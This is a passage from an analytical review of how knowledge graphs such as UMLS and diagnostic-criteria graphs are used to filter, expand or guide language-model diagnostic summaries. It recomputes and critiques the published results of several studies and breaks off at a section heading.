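The program stores this as tables of zeros and ones. In the table SUB, each row is a concept and each column is a triple, and a 1 means that the concept is the subject of the triple. In OBJ, each row is a triple and each column is a concept, and a 1 means that the concept is the object.

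```
SUB            t1 t2 t3 t4
fever           1  1  0  0
influenza       0  0  0  0
pneumonia       0  0  1  0
lung            0  0  0  1
lung cancer     0  0  0  0

OBJ   fever  influenza  pneumonia  lung  lung cancer
t1      0        1          0        0        0
t2      0        0          1        0        0
t3      0        0          0        1        0
t4      0        0          0        0        1
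```

Suppose the note mentions only fever. The starting vector, with the concepts in the same order, is q(0) = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying it by SUB gives (1, 1, 0, 0), which picks out the two triples that begin at fever. Multiplying that by OBJ gives q(1) = (0, 1, 1, 0, 0), or influenza and pneumonia. Each further hop repeats the two multiplications, so in general

q(k) = q(0) (SUB · OBJ)^k

The second hop gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), which represents the lung, and the third gives lung cancer. If several triples lead to the same concept, the program still records a 1 for it. A third table, REL, holds the relation in each triple. The program keeps the active triples from every hop, so it can write out the whole path afterwards.

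The method is fast because almost every cell is zero and the program stores only the nonzero cells. The UMLS graph in these experiments has about 407,000 concepts and 3.4 million triples, so SUB has more than a trillion cells but only 3.4 million that are nonzero. On a graphics processor, the average search took 6 milliseconds for one hop and 101 milliseconds for five. Neo4j, a widely used graph database, did not finish any five-hop search within ten seconds.

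Cheng and colleagues found that their program returned exactly the same concepts as nine other search tools, which they call perfect fidelity. This means that the program finds every link in the graph, but it does not show whether a linked diagnosis is correct for the patient. In the small graph above, a filter that allowed three hops would accept lung cancer for anyone with a fever.

### Deleting diagnoses and then adding some

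Cheng and colleagues use the search twice. In the filtering round, the program deletes any diagnosis on the model's list that lies more than k hops from every concept in the note. The expansion round adds diagnoses that the model missed. The program collects the diseases it found near the note's concepts, prompts the model to choose the relevant ones, and adds those to the filtered list.

In one example, the reference diagnoses for a ProbSum patient include diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) and newly diagnosed diabetes. From the note alone, the model listed asthma, kidney stones, high blood sugar, lactic acidosis and hypovolaemia (low blood volume). With a limit of one hop, the filter kept asthma, high blood sugar and lactic acidosis. The search then produced eleven candidate diseases, from which the model chose diabetes.

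The addition is a success, because the model had listed high blood sugar without naming the disease behind it. The deletions look more doubtful. Patients with diabetic ketoacidosis lose a lot of fluid, so hypovolaemia was probably a sensible diagnosis, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that strict filtering can remove relevant items. The final list still lacks ketoacidosis, which is the emergency, and lactic acidosis is a different disturbance with a different cause.

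It is also unclear how much the graph contributed to finding diabetes. The expansion round has the model consider the patient a second time, and a model that had already written "high blood sugar" might well have added diabetes if asked only what was missing. Cheng and colleagues do not report a second round without the graph.

### How many correct diagnoses the filter deletes

The clearest figures come from a test of the filtering round alone, with GPT-5-mini on ProbSum notes. For this test, Cheng and colleagues added a step that used SapBERT, the model of medical names also used in DR.KNOWS, to keep only those neighbours of the note's concepts whose names were close in meaning to something in the note. With the UMLS graph, a one-hop limit and a similarity threshold of 0.9, precision rose from 17.19% to 37.91%, recall fell from 46.89% to 27.18%, and the F-score rose from 23.55 to 28.67.

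Percentages hide the size of this exchange, so it helps to convert them into counts. Suppose the reference lists contain 100 diagnoses in total. A recall of 46.89% means that the model named about 47 of them. If those 47 made up 17.19% of everything it listed, the whole list had about 273 items, and 226 of them were off the reference list. The same steps give the figures after filtering:

| Per 100 reference diagnoses | Before filtering | After filtering |
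|---|---|---|
| Reference diagnoses named | 47 | 27 |
| Reference diagnoses left out | 53 | 73 |
| Off-list diagnoses | 226 | 45 |

These counts are illustrative. The published scores seem to be averages over notes, and one cannot convert such averages exactly into totals.

The filter clearly does better than chance. Deleting items at random until 72 were left would have kept about 12 correct diagnoses, and the filter kept 27. It removed roughly nine off-list diagnoses for every correct one, though the real ratio is probably somewhat worse because some off-list items were probably true diagnoses that the doctor had left out of the plan. But the filter also removed about two in five of the correct diagnoses the model had found. Whether it is worth using depends on how harmful it is to keep a wrong diagnosis compared with removing a correct one. The F-score doesn't account for that difference,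 because it gives precision and recall equal weight.

The deleted diagnoses are also unlikely to be a random sample. The model probably needs most help with diagnoses that the note does not name, and a similarity threshold of 0.9 is most likely to exclude these, because a neighbour has to be nearly a synonym of something already in the note. The scores at greater depths support this reading, since recall at that threshold stayed between 27.0% and 27.6% at every limit from one hop to five, although five hops reach far more of the graph. If the links largely determined which diagnoses survived, the extra hops should have changed recall more. The similarity test seems to have had more influence, and a program could run it without a graph. Cheng and colleagues do not report results for that test alone.

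The evaluation also lacks a comparison with a shorter list from the model itself. GPT-5-mini proposed nearly three diagnoses for every one on the reference list. Asking it for only the few it was most confident in would presumably also have raised precision and lowered recall, so these results don't show whether the graph is better than the model at choosing which diagnoses to remove.

The choice of graph also matters. With PrimeKG, the graph that Wang and colleagues used for disease prediction, the one-hop filter at the same threshold cut recall from 47.51% to 11.57% and the F-score from 19.38 to 14.06. Cheng and colleagues also tried keeping a fixed number of the most similar neighbours, from 10 to 30, instead of using a threshold. This did less harm with PrimeKG, but none of their 40 PrimeKG settings matched the unfiltered model, while every UMLS setting beat it.

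### Ratings of the filtered summaries

Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini rate the diagnoses of three other models on PDSQI-9, a rating scale for AI summaries of clinical notes. They report scores on seven of its items, where higher is better. The main text describes "consistent improvements across several dimensions", including accuracy, organization and succinctness, for all three models, but the full scores in the appendix support this for only one of the two datasets.

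The two datasets are DDXPlus, a large set of synthetic patients with symptoms and matching diagnoses, and ProbSum, which has real notes. The table gives the average of the seven items with the UMLS graph and a limit of five hops.

| Dataset and model | Model alone | After filtering | After expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbSum, GPT-4.1 | 3.96 | 3.32 | 2.09 |
| ProbSum, Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.53 | 3.38 | 2.90 |
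| ProbSum, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.95 | 3.26 | 1.58 |
| DDXPlus, GPT-4.1 | 3.56 | 3.59 | 3.82 |
| DDXPlus, Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.47 | 3.80 | 3.84 |
| DDXPlus, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.07 | 3.36 | 3.30 |

On the real notes, the complete method lowered every model's average score, and GPT-4.1, the strongest of the three, lost almost half. Filtering alone helped only Llama. The results with PrimeKG follow the same pattern.

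The scores on individual items help explain the drop. Filtering raised GPT-4.1's succinctness on ProbSum from 4.59 to a perfect 5.00, as expected from a shorter list, but thoroughness fell from 3.00 to 1.25 and usefulness from 4.01 to 2.18. The expansion round brought thoroughness back up to 2.05, but accuracy, which started at 4.29, fell to 1.84, evidently because the model had chosen many candidates that the notes did not support.

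Cheng and colleagues suggest that results on ProbSum improved little because the notes already contain most of the relevant concepts. That might explain a gain of zero, but it doesn't explain such a large loss. The method's better results on synthetic patients are unsurprising, because DDXPlus generated its patients from a medical knowledge base, so the links between their symptoms and diseases already resemble the links in a graph. Real notes are messier, and the ProbSum rows are the relevant ones for anyone thinking of using the method on a ward.

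### More hops and fine-tuned models

The five-hop limit is probably part of the problem. On UMLS, most reference diagnoses lie within one or two hops of a concept in the note, while on PrimeKG some are four or five hops away. A longer limit therefore lets more correct diagnoses through the filter, but it also lets through more wrong ones and makes the expansion round much harder. For an average ProbSum note, PrimeKG gave 215 candidate diagnoses within two hops and 42,533 within five. (PrimeKG describes only 17,080 diseases, so the second figure must include duplicates or other kinds of concepts.) Even 215 candidates is a long list for a model to choose from.

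Cheng and colleagues saw the effect of this noise when they trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, on notes with the neighbours added. Qwen's F-score was about 27 with neighbours from one UMLS hop, 13 with neighbours from up to two hops and 6 with up to three. Llama's scores were 24, 15 and 8. The researchers report that training on the notes alone worked better.

Models already fine-tuned on labelled notes improved little after the two rounds and sometimes got worse. Filtering lowered their recall for only a small gain in precision, and expansion did not restore their original performance. Cheng and colleagues give three explanations. Fine-tuned models learn which diseases doctors in that hospital list for such patients, and many of those patterns are missing from a general graph. The filter then deletes correct predictions because the graph lacks the link. The models have also had no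 practice in choosing from hundreds of candidates.

They conclude that the method is most useful where labelled data are scarce, as with rare diseases. That is plausible, but the first two explanations might apply equally to a strong general model, which has also learned much medicine that the graph lacks. GPT-4.1 had no special training for ProbSum, yet its ratings fell further after filtering than those of the two small models.

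### Milder uses of the check

Part of the damage comes from treating a missing link as a refutation. A program can avoid this by distinguishing claims that the graph contradicts from claims that it does not cover. *KGARevion* (2024), a system for answering biomedical questions, makes a similar distinction. A language model first breaks its answer into triples, such as a drug that treats a disease. The program removes a triple if both concepts are in the graph and a model fine-tuned on the graph judges the triple false. If the program cannot find one of the concepts, it keeps the triple because the graph may be incomplete.

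Applied to diagnostic summaries, this rule would protect a diagnosis that the linker failed to match. It would not protect a diagnosis whose concept is in the graph but lacks a suitable link, which may be the case for hypovolaemia in the ProbSum example. The outcome then depends on the fine-tuned judge, which can make mistakes.

Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, go further and use the graph only to find omissions. They worked on AI scribes, which write a clinical note from a recorded conversation. Their program builds a graph from the transcript, finds concepts missing from the draft note, and gives the model a list of them with the lines that mention each one. The model then adds a sentence for each item that the lines support.

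In 45 rehabilitation sessions, this raised the share of the therapists' claims that appeared in the AI notes for every model tested. For GPT-5 Pro, the share rose from 43.4% to 46.6%. Precision fell because the longer notes contained more that the therapists had not written down, but a language model checked 4,703 of the added claims against the transcripts and found support for 75%. Hossain and colleagues also ran the control missing from the diabetes case, in which the model got a second look at the full transcript without the list of missing concepts. Providing the list recovered about 5% more of the therapists' concepts, in relative terms, than the second look alone.

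They considered using the same graph to delete unsupported claims but decided against it. Only 58–62% of the graph's concepts could be matched to UMLS, and each graph contained 8–15% of the concepts in the therapist's note. A filter based on the graph would have rejected most of what the therapists had written. They call the graph "a coverage signal, not a filter". Their graphs came from conversations, so the percentages do not carry over to SNOMED CT, but the same reasoning applies to any graph with large gaps.

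Their method resembles the expansion round of *LogosKG*, which did so badly on ProbSum, but each item on the scribe's list comes with a quotation from this patient's visit. The model only has to check that the quotation supports the item. A candidate from UMLS is a disease near one of the patient's findings in a general vocabulary, so the model has to work out whether the patient has it.

A third option is to consult the graph only when the model is unsure. Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, had GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 judge each answer to a multiple-choice medical question as true, false or unknown. If the model marked any answer unknown, the program fetched that answer's SNOMED CT definition and synonyms, and the model judged all the answers again. On 1,000 MedReason questions, GPT-5.5's accuracy on individual answers rose from 92.0% to 96.2%. On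 100 of the questions, repeating the judgement without SNOMED CT raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

The numbers behind this apparently strong evidence for the ontology don't fit together well. GPT-5.5 marked about 95 of the 3,996 answers as unknown, and 64 of those became correct. A gain of 4.2 points is about 168 answers, so more than half of the improvement came from answers that the model had already called true or false. One likely reason is that the model could work by elimination in the second judgement, where the printed prompt shows all the options together and includes the statement that exactly one is correct. In the first judgement, it saw each option alone. For DeepSeek-R1, the reported gain is impossible if the procedure ran as described. Only about 14 answers were unknown, so at most 14 questions, or 56 answers, went to a second judgement, but a gain of 2.3 points needs about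 92 corrections. Checking only uncertain diagnoses is still sensible, but this experiment does not show how much SNOMED CT adds.

### Training a model to judge paths

All of these filters use fixed rules or a model's existing judgement. Another option is to train a model to judge whether a graph path fits a particular patient. This model could replace the crude test of whether a path exists. It could also serve as a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training to help it improve.

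In *Brittleness and Promise*, Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on ProbSum. They argue that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with many problems in computer science. Starting from the concepts in 326 notes, they followed UMLS links up to two hops. A path counted as valid if it ended at one of the patient's reference diagnoses and as invalid otherwise. This gave 27,535 training examples, which they turned into five tasks. In three, the model had to pick the valid path or paths from a set of two or ten. In the other two, it had to predict the next hop or complete a partial path.

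They trained three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in eight ways. The simplest was ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers. Others averaged the weights of two fine-tuned models, used pairs of better and worse answers as training data, or used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and earns a reward for correct ones. The most successful method overall trained the model to pick a path and reproduce a stronger model's written explanation of the choice, then applied reinforcement learning.

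Fine-tuning made the models much better at picking the one valid path out of ten. Qwen2.5's score, measured by word overlap with the right answer, rose from 19 to 85, Gemma's from 27 to 84, and Qwen3's from 5 to 77. But the same training made Qwen2.5 worse at choosing between two paths, where its score fell from 79 to 34.

Khatwani and colleagues then asked the trained models to list diagnoses from the ProbSum test notes. The ROUGE-L scores show almost no benefit:

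| Model | No training | Trained on diagnoses | Best path judge's training | Best result from any path training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.10 | 22.71 | 12.98 | 21.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.73 | 22.19 | 15.93 | 19.47 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.50 | 20.74 | 22.17 | 22.17 |

The Qwen2.5 model that judged paths best was much worse at diagnosis than the untrained version. Qwen3 improved a lot, but from an extremely low start, and training it directly on diagnoses worked better. When another language model rated the models on PDSQI-9, Qwen2.5's average rose from 2.68 to 2.79, while Qwen3 and Gemma got worse.

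The idea may fail because a path from a finding to a disease, unlike a finished sudoku, does not contain everything needed to check it. The path lacks the evidence that this patient has the disease, so a judge still has to diagnose the patient. The training labels also count a path as valid based on where it ends, whatever steps it takes. One valid example runs from "Elevated K" (high potassium) through a search list of terms about chronic kidney disease to "K excess", which means the same as the starting point. The scoring marked the model wrong for predicting that this path ends at "Hyperkalemia", the usual medical name for the condition. A model can learn which paths count as valid in such data without learning anything a doctor would call reasoning.

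Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, offer a different explanation. They attribute the poor transfer to the lack of a curriculum that teaches a model simple medical facts and then how to combine them. They generated 24,660 multiple-choice questions from UMLS paths of one to three hops. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 learned from most of them by ordinary fine-tuning, and from the last 5,000 by reinforcement learning with a reward in two parts:

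R = R_answer + R_path

R_answer is 0.1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. R_path depends on coverage, the share of the words in the correct path that appear in the model's reasoning:

R_path = min(1.2 × coverage + 0.3, 1.5)

The 0.3 applies only if the reasoning matches at least two of those words, and a penalty for repetition reduces the total. On 3,675 new questions, the model trained with this reward reached 83.62% accuracy, against 75.95% for a model trained only by fine-tuning on all the training questions. The reward-trained model's lead was largest on paths of four and five hops, longer than any in training, where it also beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

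The result shows that path rewards can teach a model to combine facts from a graph, but it is weaker evidence about patients. The test questions came from the same graph as the training questions, so a model that has learned the graph's contents has an advantage that it would not have with a hospital note. The reward also checks whether the reasoning mentions the right concepts, not whether it relates them correctly. Under the formula, a wrong answer that mentions every word in the path earns 0.5, while a right answer that mentions none earns 0.1. Kansal and Jha did not test their model on ProbSum, so their explanation of the earlier failure is still a conjecture.

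A test on patient records suggests that the reward contributes little to diagnosis. In *Lung-R1*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a graph of 59,038 lung medicine concepts and trained Qwen2.5 models on questions from the graph and on 3,569 hospital records. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct diagnoses, claims that the graph supports, and valid paths. On 300 new records, the larger model's agreement with the reference diagnosis, scored from 0 to 5, was 4.3575 before reinforcement learning and 4.3583 after it. Its score on written questions about lung medicine rose more clearly, from 4.298 to 4.416.

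Most of the improvement in diagnosis came from training on the hospital records. The smaller model scored 3.70 without any training, 3.49 after training on the graph questions alone, 4.26 after training on the records alone, and 4.35 after training on both. Zeng, Fu and colleagues also used the graph in the training on records, to write out a chain of reasoning from each patient's findings to the diagnosis. Removing those chains lowered the smaller model's score by 0.16 and the larger one's by 0.05.

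## Graphs built from diagnostic criteria

Most of the graphs in these experiments came from general sources, whose links show that a finding and a disease are related but not how strongly one points to the other. Some researchers therefore blame the choice of graph rather than the use of one. Many diseases already have published criteria for which findings establish a diagnosis, and a program can store those criteria as a graph.

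For *DiReCT*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) had specialists build a separate graph from diagnostic criteria for each of 25 disease categories, including stroke, asthma and diabetes. They argued that UMLS lacks the details doctors need for a diagnosis, such as thresholds for test results.

### Heart failure as a link and as a rule

In heart failure, the heart cannot pump enough blood to meet the body's needs. A UMLS vocabulary can classify it as a heart disease, record the heart as its site and perhaps link it to breathlessness. These facts are correct, but asthma, pneumonia and anaemia also cause breathlessness, so the link doesn't help a doctor distinguish heart failure from them.

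The DiReCT graph for heart failure has four stages:

| Stage | Supporting findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected heart failure | Risk factors such as hypertension; symptoms such as breathlessness; signs such as fluid in the legs |
| Strongly suspected heart failure | NT-proBNP above 125 pg/mL; BNP above 35 pg/mL |
| Heart failure | Abnormal heart ultrasound, such as a left atrial volume above 34 mL/m² |
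| Subtype | Ejection fraction of about 40% or less (reduced), 41–49% (mildly reduced), or about 50% or more (preserved) |

BNP and NT-proBNP are substances that a strained heart releases into the blood. The ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat.

Breathlessness justifies only a suspicion here, and no number of symptoms can replace the ultrasound. The criteria could also catch errors that a general graph cannot, such as the pulmonary embolism the model listed for the woman with influenza. Doctors normally confirm an embolism with a scan, and her record has none. The criteria could also reveal a diagnosis the model missed. Her creatinine had more than doubled, which would normally meet the definition of acute kidney injury if the rise was recent.

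The heart failure graph still doesn't specify whether a patient needs one or all of the findings it lists, which are separated only by semicolons. A doctor knows that one of the two blood tests is enough and that no patient needs every listed symptom, of which there are more than a dozen. A language model using the graph has to supply that knowledge itself.

### From a suspected to a confirmed diagnosis

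Each DiReCT graph is a tree that starts at a suspected disease and branches towards final diagnoses. Its links connect findings to the diagnoses they support, and diagnoses to the possible next ones. The 25 trees contain 101 diagnoses, of which 65 are final.

Wang and colleagues tested language models on 511 notes from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the hospital database behind ProbSum. Each note has a single main discharge diagnosis, and the researchers removed any text that revealed it. Nine physicians marked an average of 8.5 passages per note as support for the steps towards the diagnosis, and explained why each passage counts as evidence. Three senior specialists checked their work.

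The program uses the same language model for three jobs. The model first reads the whole note and chooses one of the 25 categories. It then goes through the note part by part and copies out the passages relevant to that category. Finally, it moves down the tree. At each stage it receives the copied passages, the possible next diagnoses and their criteria, and it chooses a diagnosis that the passages support. It stops if they support none.

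A hypothetical patient has breathlessness, swollen legs, an NT-proBNP of 2,400 pg/mL, and an ultrasound showing an enlarged left atrium and an ejection fraction of 30%. The model should pass through all four stages and end at heart failure with reduced ejection fraction. Without the ultrasound, it should stop at "strongly suspected heart failure". That answer is useful in a diagnostic summary because the doctor can see which test is missing.

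### How much the criteria helped

Wang and colleagues gave the models either the names of the 65 final diagnoses alone, the trees without the criteria, or the trees with the criteria. Accuracy is the share of notes with the correct final diagnosis. The explanation score is calculated over every passage that the model or the physicians selected. It is the share that both selected, with matching reasons and for the same diagnosis.

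| Model | Accuracy: names only | Accuracy: trees | Accuracy: trees and criteria | Explanation: names only | Explanation: trees | Explanation: trees and criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.6% | 61.0% | 61.1% | 7.4% | 21.0% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 50.2% | 60.6% | 65.2% | 3.4% | 12.4% | 15.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.3% | 45.5% | 41.3% | 2.5% | 10.3% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.0% | 36.4% | 34.4% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

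These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the differences between the columns are still informative.

The weaker the model, the more the trees raised its accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model without them, did slightly better with a bare list of names than with the full graph, though the prompts also differed and Wang and colleagues warn that this comparison is only a rough guide. Adding the criteria to the trees raised accuracy noticeably only for Llama 3 70B. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy barely changed, and the other two models got slightly worse. This may be partly because many errors occurred before the criteria could help. With the full graph, GPT-4 Turbo chose the wrong category for 19% of the notes, which accounts for about half of its wrong diagnoses, and the program cannot switch trees after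 choosing the wrong one.

Explanation scores are much better with the graph, but this test is partly circular because the physicians had to follow the same trees and criteria when they annotated the notes. A model with the graph in its prompt therefore had the framework behind the reference explanations, while a model without it could lose points for a sound explanation that used different reasoning. The accuracy score is less affected by this problem because the discharge diagnoses came from hospital doctors who had never seen the graph.

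The problem is clearest in the 73 notes that lacked enough evidence for the doctors' final diagnosis. Wang and colleagues had physicians add one finding to each, such as a result consistent with *Haemophilus influenzae* in the note of a patient with bacterial pneumonia. The researchers suspect that the database had lost some test results, which is plausible, since some notes had an empty section for the sputum culture. Some doctors may also have made the diagnosis without meeting the criteria. In either case, one note in seven did not fit the graph until physicians changed it.

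Wang and colleagues also ran the models on the original versions of these 73 notes, which is the most direct test of whether criteria prevent diagnoses that the findings do not justify. GPT-4 Turbo stopped before a final diagnosis in 7 notes when it had only the trees and in 13 when it also had the criteria. Even with the criteria, it named the doctors' diagnosis in 19 notes that lacked the evidence for it, and it presumably reached some other diagnosis in most of the remaining 41. In some cases it accepted a cough as evidence of bacterial pneumonia.

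The number of correct answers on these notes fell from 24 to 19 when the criteria were added. The scoring counts stopping as an error even when it is justified, so a model that followed the criteria perfectly would have scored close to zero.

### Weights for different kinds of findings

The DiReCT graphs required a lot of specialists' time. *medIKAL* (Jia, Duan and colleagues, 2024) took a less labor-intensive approach, using a large general graph of about 1.7 million concepts from Chinese medical journals and giving different weights to different kinds of entries in the patient's record.

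Their program has a language model summarise the record and make a first diagnosis without the graph. A second model finds the medical terms in the summary, and the program matches each one to the graph and collects the diseases one hop away. Each disease receives the weight of every term that leads to it:

score of a disease = Σ weight of each linked term

A symptom has a weight of 0.63, an existing disease 0.16, a drug 0.14 and a test 0.04. A disease linked to two of the patient's symptoms and one of their drugs therefore scores 0.63 + 0.63 + 0.14 = 1.40.

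The program then merges the highest-scoring diseases with the model's first guesses, so a correct guess is kept even if the graph search misses it. It ranks the merged list by how close each disease is to the patient's terms, adding 1/d to its score for each term d hops away. Finally, the language model fills in a form for each leading candidate, rating from 0 to 10 how well the disease fits the symptoms, history and other parts of the record. It normally keeps a disease that earns more than 60% of the possible points.

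Jia and colleagues tested this on a new set of 10,450 Chinese medical records, with Qwen models of three sizes. The F-score rose slightly at every size, from 35.48 to 36.93 for the smallest model, from 37.01 to 38.12 for the middle one, and from 39.06 to 40.37 for the largest. The smallest model's F-score fell to 34.55 when the researchers left out its first guesses and to 34.63 when they gave every term the same weight. Both scores are lower than the model's score alone, so the graph made results worse when either safeguard was missing.

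The weights are questionable because they measure how often doctors mention a kind of finding, not how strongly it supports a diagnosis. Jia and colleagues calculated them from the share of each kind of term in textbook passages about diagnosis and in the diagnostic evidence of 500 records. A symptom counts for 17 times as much as a test, although in the heart failure criteria symptoms only raise a suspicion that tests must confirm.

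Jia and colleagues describe an error case in which a patient had an ejection fraction of 27%, and explain that a program could match this to a node for a raised, reduced or normal value. The DiReCT criteria would settle which node is correct, but they might not have led to the right diagnosis. The doctors had recorded cardiac amyloidosis, in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart, and the model answered with chronic heart failure.

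### Symptom links taken from UMLS

Extracting the diagnostic part of UMLS might be another way to avoid the specialists' work. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) built such a graph from the 2025AA release for a program that questions patients about their symptoms. The graph has 129,815 diagnoses, 340,842 symptoms and 82,813 links between them.

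Those totals show how little UMLS contains about symptoms. Each link joins one diagnosis to one symptom, so at least 47,000 of the diagnoses, more than a third, have no linked symptoms. At least three quarters of the symptoms are not linked to any diagnosis. Abbasian and colleagues also acknowledge that the links were not selected for how specific or common a symptom is.

Their program starts with the symptoms that a patient mentions and retrieves up to eight linked diagnoses, which it treats as equally likely. It then chooses the question that should reduce its uncertainty the most. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

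H = −Σ b × log₂ b

Here b is the weight of each remaining diagnosis. Eight equally likely diagnoses have an entropy of 3 bits. If four of them are linked to fever, either answer to a question about fever removes four diagnoses and leaves 2 bits. Two more such questions would leave a single diagnosis. The program asks at most five questions and passes the result to a language model.

The test used 1,034 synthetic cases with about half of each patient's symptoms hidden, and a simulated patient answered the program's questions. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, ranked the exact reference diagnosis first in 58–71% of cases with the program's help and in 1–11% without it.

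Much of this gap does not come from the graph. The models on their own never received the hidden symptoms and could not ask for them. A better comparison would have let each model ask five questions of its own. The scoring also required the exact name of the diagnosis, and the program passed UMLS names to the models. By broad disease category, the models were right 75–84% of the time on their own and 89–91% with the program. Three respiratory infections made up two thirds of the cases, and answering "viral sinusitis" every time would have scored 29% on exact names, better than any model alone.

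The rule for removing diagnoses would also be risky outside a simulation. If a patient reports a symptom, the program deletes every diagnosis not linked to it, so gaps in UMLS can eliminate the correct disease, as they can in graph filtering. If the patient denies a symptom, the program deletes every diagnosis linked to it. For a patient who has influenza without a cough, the program could delete the correct diagnosis after one question.

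### A graph from one guideline

Polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS) is a good test case for graphs built from diagnostic criteria, because doctors define it by such criteria. It is a hormonal condition that affects about 10% of women of reproductive age. A diagnosis requires two of three features: irregular periods, raised levels or visible effects of male hormones, and ovaries with many follicles on ultrasound. The doctor must also exclude other causes, such as thyroid disease.

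*Mapis* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract a graph from the 2023 international guideline and related papers. This takes far less of specialists' time than the DiReCT method. The two-of-three rule is written into the program itself. One prompt checks periods and visible signs of excess hormones, then blood tests if necessary. Another checks the ultrasound if the patient has only one feature so far, and a third looks for other causes. Each prompt includes relevant passages from the graph.

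They tested the program on 170 patients at a hospital in Shenzhen, some with PCOS and the others with abnormal bleeding from a different disorder of ovulation. GPT-4.1 ran the full program, and they also removed one part at a time:

| Version | Accuracy | Correct patients out of 170 |
|---|---|---|
| Full program with graph | 91.76% | 156 |
| Guideline text in place of the graph | 87.65% | 149 |
| No graph | 85.29% | 145 |
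| One prompt in place of the specialised prompts | 85.29% | 145 |
| No check for other causes | 86.47% | 147 |

The version with the graph diagnosed 11 more of the 170 patients correctly than the version without it, but only seven more than the version that retrieved passages of the guideline as ordinary text. A difference of seven could be chance unless the graph version was right in nearly all the cases where the two differed. Most of the benefit of the criteria may therefore come from having them in the prompt in any form. The one full prompt that He and colleagues print also includes the main thresholds as fixed text, above the passages from the graph. If the version without a graph kept that text, it still had part of the guideline.

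The check for other causes seems useful. Without it, the program wrongly diagnosed PCOS in about 15 women, compared with about 7 for the full program. These counts assume 108 women with PCOS, which fits the published scores, although He and colleagues describe 100.

They also discuss a false positive in a woman with mild acne, a score of 1 for excess body hair and normal testosterone. They attribute the error to the program applying the guideline too rigidly. But the printed prompt sets the threshold for body hair at 2 and describes acne alone as weak evidence, so the model seems to have failed to follow the rule. A program can avoid this kind of mistake by comparing the numbers itself instead of leaving the comparison to a language model.

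Agreement with the guideline is a fair measure of success here, since no separate test for PCOS exists beyond its criteria. The criteria for bacterial pneumonia, by contrast, are only a way to find out whether bacteria are infecting the lung. For diseases like that, a program can agree with the guideline and still be wrong about the patient.

### Coverage and upkeep

A diagnostic summary has to cover every condition the patient has. Mapis covers only one disease. The DiReCT categories include neither influenza nor kidney disease, so they would miss two of the four diagnoses of the woman with influenza. Each DiReCT note also has only one diagnosis, while ProbSum notes average three or four.

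Won, Kook and Jo (2026), in *Think Like a Doctor*, built a broader graph from the decision trees in medical textbooks, with 338 diseases and 3,935 links to symptoms, causes and risk factors. They measured its coverage on 50,289 emergency department visits. The records named a disease for 20,672 of these visits and listed only findings, such as abdominal pain or fainting, for the rest. The graph covered 15,252 of the visits with a disease, which is 74% of those visits and 30% of all visits.

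In the main test, a model interviewed a simulated patient and then gave a diagnosis. All 275 test patients had diseases in the graph. GPT-4.1-mini's first diagnosis was correct for 14% of patients on its own and 22% with the graph. Some of this gain may come from longer interviews, since the model took twice as many turns with the graph. In a separate test on patients whose diseases were missing from the graph, the system found none of the correct diagnoses.

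Won and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they added an "Other" label for diseases outside the graph, and the system recognised about 90% of patients with such diseases. The label made the system somewhat less accurate on diseases in the graph, but it is a sensible precaution for any graph of criteria, because a checker should mark a diagnosis as unchecked when it has no criteria for it. Second, they enlarged the graph to 528 diseases, but they took the symptoms, causes and risk factors of the new diseases from patient records. Those records show what some patients with a disease had, but not which findings are enough to establish it.

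Covering more diseases with real criteria would take more of the work that Wang and colleagues did. Eight specialists, apart from the physicians who annotated the notes, built their graphs for 25 disease categories and filled gaps in the guidelines from their own experience. Someone would also have to revise each graph whenever its guideline changed. The DiReCT graph for Alzheimer's disease, published in 2024, cites criteria from 1984, which an expert group revised in 2011.

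## The argument that the graph adds little to a capable model

A graph of diagnostic criteria is worth building and updating only if it contains useful information that the model lacks, and sceptics doubt that it does. They point out that the published gains are small and hard to attribute to the graph, and that a capable model has already learned most of what a public medical graph contains. They also argue that many of the remaining errors are reasoning errors, which extra facts won't correct.

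Most of the evidence for this argument comes from exam questions, which limits what it can prove about diagnostic summaries. But an exam question has one right answer, which makes it easy to compare the same model with and without a graph. Researchers have run that comparison on several models released in 2026.

### Which UMLS the studies used

Zeng and colleagues reviewed 25 studies from 2020 to 2025 that add UMLS to a language model, mostly to answer medical questions. Twenty-one of them do not state which UMLS release they used. The other four name four different releases, which range from about 3.4 to 4.7 million concepts. When one system outscores another, readers usually can't tell whether the reason is a better design or a different release.

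Most of the studies use only two of the 23 tables in the Metathesaurus, those for names and relations. They leave out the definitions, for example, so a model may receive a line such as "pneumonia, has finding site, lung" and nothing more about either concept. Many studies cut the graph down further. QA-GNN, a 2021 system that later researchers use as a baseline, keeps only two source vocabularies, DrugBank and the Disease Database, and so only about 9,000 of the millions of concepts in UMLS. When Zeng and colleagues ran a linker over MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, it found an average of 67.5 concepts per question with all of UMLS but only one with those two vocabularies.

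### Retraining two systems with an empty graph

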